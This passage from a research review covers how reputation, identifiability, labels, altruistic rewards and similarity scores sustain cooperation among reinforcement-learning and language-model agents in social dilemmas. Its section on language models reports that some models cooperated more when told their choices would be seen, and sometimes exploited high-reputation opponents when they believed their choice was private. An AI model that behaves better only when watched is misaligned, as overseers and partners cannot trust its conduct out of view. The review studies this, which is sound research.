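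The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it assumes that every alarm takes the longest possible time, so cooperation might survive on somewhat slower networks. The model has only two players, who know each other, so an alarm never has to identify the culprit. Mordo and colleagues also assume that alarms always arrive. If agents kept resending them, a channel that lost some alarms would presumably act like a slower one.

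### Groups with and without visible identities

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) compared identifiable and anonymous groups in a game called Clean Up. Five players move around a 23 × 16 grid with an orchard and a river. Each apple a player picks is worth 1 point. Pollution builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, so someone has to leave the orchard to clean it. Everyone benefits from the cleaning, but the cleaner picks no apples meanwhile. Players can also fine one another, which takes 4 points from the sender and 40 from the target.

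The researchers put 120 people in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in which members could tell each other apart and see who had cleaned, and seven in which they largely could not. Half the groups played the anonymous episodes first.

For the simulation, the researchers trained 120 agents for each condition, every one with its own network, and tested them in 24 fixed groups over seven episodes. Besides apples, these agents had a built-in concern for reputation:

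$$r_i = -\alpha\,\max(\bar c - c_{\text{self}},\,0) \;-\; \beta\,\max(c_{\text{self}}-\bar c,\,0).$$

Here $c_{\text{self}}$ is how much pollution the agent has cleaned and $\bar c$ is the group's average. The weight $\alpha$ was between 2.4 and 3.0, and $\beta$ between 0.16 and 0.20. At the midpoints of these ranges, an agent loses 27 points for cleaning 10 units less than the average and 1.8 points for cleaning 10 units more.

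Both people and agents cleaned and earned more when they were identifiable. The table gives the F-ratios, which compare the variation between the two conditions with the variation within them. They do not measure the size of the difference. All the differences were significant at p < 0.0001.

| Change when identifiable | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| More cleaning | 1,090.7 | 199.4 |
| Higher group reward | 2,030.3 | 89.4 |
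| More turn-taking at the river | 758.3 | 29.4 |
| Less division of the river into territories | 432.0 | 138.4 |

The match in how groups organised the work is the most informative result, because the reward has no term for turns or territories. The rise in cleaning is less surprising, because the designers gave the agents a reason to keep up with the group average and identifiability gave them the information to do it. Ordinary self-interested learners mostly fail to cooperate in Clean Up.

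Most of the same researchers returned to the subject in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). They conclude that anonymity "destroys cooperation" in this game for both people and agents, but they do not claim that concern for reputation is the only possible explanation. Groups in the 2021 tests stayed together for several episodes, so the tests compared groups with and without recognition and did not cover encounters between strangers who never meet again.

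### When knowing the opponent does harm

An agent can use an opponent's identity to retaliate or to pick a victim. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, August 2026) tested this with 32 deep Q-learning agents. Each agent chose a partner for a prisoner's dilemma after seeing every candidate's recent actions. In half of the settings, the agents also saw each candidate's identifying number. Every setting had 20 runs of 200,000 rounds.

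When agents saw only a candidate's last action, adding the number sharply lowered mutual cooperation, to less than 30% of interactions. When they saw the last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, and adding the number made no clear difference.

The researchers explain this by how much each side has to learn. A defector only needs to find one agent that keeps cooperating and learn to exploit that agent. A cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn to retaliate against each cheater separately. With a longer history, the cooperator can instead learn a general rule, such as "defect against agents that often defect".

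Son and colleagues also ran games without partner choice or numbers, in which each agent met random neighbours on a graph. With their payoffs of 0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.3, the formula for permanent retaliation gives a minimum continuation probability of only 0.2 for cooperation, but agents with many neighbours still usually ended up defecting. On random graphs where each pair of agents was linked with probability above 0.2, most runs reached complete mutual defection. The researchers compare having more neighbours to having a lower continuation probability, because an agent is less likely to face the same behaviour twice in a row.

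### Language models in anonymous matches

In *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, May 2026), five copies of a language model played the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as above. All ten pairs played in each episode. The agents never learned who their partner was and could not link a partner to an earlier episode. However, the encounters were not one-shot, because each match lasted ten rounds against the same partner, and an agent could see that partner's moves in the match and retaliate.

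In some groups, the researchers told two of the five agents to keep cooperating and to forgive occasional defections. The other three agents then cooperated 9 percentage points more often among reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, but about 10 points less often among ordinary instruction-tuned models.

In a separate test, models played single rounds against strangers who had a public score from −5 to +5. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. Telling the models that future opponents would see their choice raised cooperation by 12 points in reasoning models and 4 points in instruction-tuned models. When reasoning models believed their choice was private, they sometimes defected more against opponents with a score of +5 than against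 those with +4.

These results come from five models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. But they suggest that a reputation score can influence behaviour towards a stranger even without a name or a second meeting.

### A reputation label

A label can travel with an agent and tell strangers how it has behaved. One well-studied rule, called stern judging, labels an agent "good" if it cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones, and "bad" otherwise. Suppose everyone cooperates only with good partners. An agent that defects against a good partner earns 5 instead of 3 but becomes bad. Its next partner defects against it and keeps its own good label, because the defection was justified. The agent can regain its label by cooperating in that round, for a payoff of 0 instead of 3. With the payoffs used above, defecting does not pay if

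$$3\delta \ge 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \ge \tfrac{2}{3},$$

regardless of how many agents there are. The label replaces both recognition and a second meeting with the same partner, although the agent must still expect to meet someone else.

Learning agents may not find this solution. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) paired ten Q-learning agents at random under stern judging. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point and its partner gained 5. Models in which agents copy successful neighbours predict about 70% cooperation in this case, but the Q-learners did hardly better than under a rule that labelled everyone bad. Even when the partner gained 10 points, they cooperated only about 40% of the time.

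Even with a good labelling rule, universal defection remains an equilibrium, and while agents' behaviour is still changing, their labels are a poor guide to what they will do next. The labels are also as arbitrary as a learned code. Cooperating only with agents labelled "bad" can work just as well as cooperating only with those labelled "good", provided that everyone does it, and some populations split between the two conventions.

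Anastassacos and colleagues found two partial remedies. When 20% of the agents were fixed to the intended strategy from the start, the rest reliably learned to cooperate. The second remedy rewarded each agent partly for how well its policy would do against a copy of itself, which raised cooperation to at most 75%. Combining this reward with only 5% fixed agents raised cooperation to at least 90%. When agents also had to learn to label one another, cooperation reached 80%, but only with that reward and half of the population fixed.

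The label's content also matters, because a bare list of past actions does not show whether a defection was a justified punishment. *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, II* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies when cooperation is possible with such records. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) lets players see a few of a stranger's past actions. It finds that a small share of players with fixed strategies undermines earlier solutions, but that a different mix of strategies can still sustain cooperation.

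Real rating systems have further weaknesses, which Wolitzky illustrates with online markets. A trader with a bad rating can leave and come back under a new name. Communities can discourage this by treating newcomers worse at first, though this also hurts honest newcomers. Rating systems also depend on people rating honestly. On eBay, sellers retaliated against buyers who gave them bad ratings by rating them badly too, so in 2008 the site switched to rating sellers only.

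### Concern for others in the reward

An agent that adds $w$ times its partner's payoff to its own may not need to know who the partner is. Against a cooperator, it gets $3+3w$ for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so it cooperates if $w$ is at least 2/3. Against a defector, it gets $5w$ for cooperating and $1+w$ for defecting, so it cooperates if $w$ is at least 1/4. An agent with $w$ above 2/3 therefore cooperates with any stranger, even in a single anonymous round. At $w=1$, two such agents in effect share a reward, though they may still lack a common code.

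Researchers have used several versions of this idea in Clean Up. One penalises an agent when its rewards rise too far above the others' average, which discourages it from eating apples while others clean. Another gives each agent a target ratio between its own reward and everyone else's. Based on how these methods work rather than on a test, Hughes and colleagues consider anonymity very unlikely to affect such agents, because their reasons to cooperate do not depend on identifying anyone.

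But a selfish partner can exploit such an agent, earning 5 while the agent earns 0. Hughes and colleagues cite simulations in which concern for others did not evolve when selection depended on each agent's own rewards, but could evolve when the success of group members was linked. Likewise, an owner who cares only about its own agent's score has little reason to give it concern for others.

### A similarity score

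Agents can also cooperate in a single anonymous round if they can see how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) analyses a game in which two owners each choose a policy for their agent. Before acting, each agent sees one number that measures how different the two policies are. An owner who makes their agent more selfish also makes it less similar to the other agent, which may then defect.

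In the main example, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent's policy is a threshold. The agent sees a number equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and it cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate.

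Suppose one owner lowers its threshold to 0.8. The gap becomes 0.2, so its agent cooperates 60% of the time and the other agent 80%. Defecting always adds 1 point to an agent's own payoff, and the partner's cooperation always adds 3, so the owner expects $0.4 + 3\times 0.8 = 2.8$ points instead of 3. In general, lowering the threshold by a small amount $x$ reduces the owner's expected payoff by $x$ points, so neither owner wants to do it.

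One theorem shows that any outcome, even an unequal one, is an equilibrium under some measure of difference between policies, provided it gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. A second theorem covers symmetric games in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff. If the measure treats both players alike, rates copies as the most similar and reveals little about very different policies, then any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff.

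Finding these equilibria by training is harder. The researchers built a more complex one-shot dilemma for neural networks, with a payoff of −1 each for full cooperation and −5 each for mutual defection. When two networks started from random weights and took turns learning the best response to each other, none of 26 runs led to cooperation. In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.8. The networks cooperated almost fully after the initial training, but cooperated less once they began training against each other.

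The method works without names, memories or another meeting, but it needs a score that both agents can trust. A message saying "I am a copy of you" would not be enough, because a defector would have every reason to send it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could supply the score, or that agents might be able to see that their policies came from the same code base.
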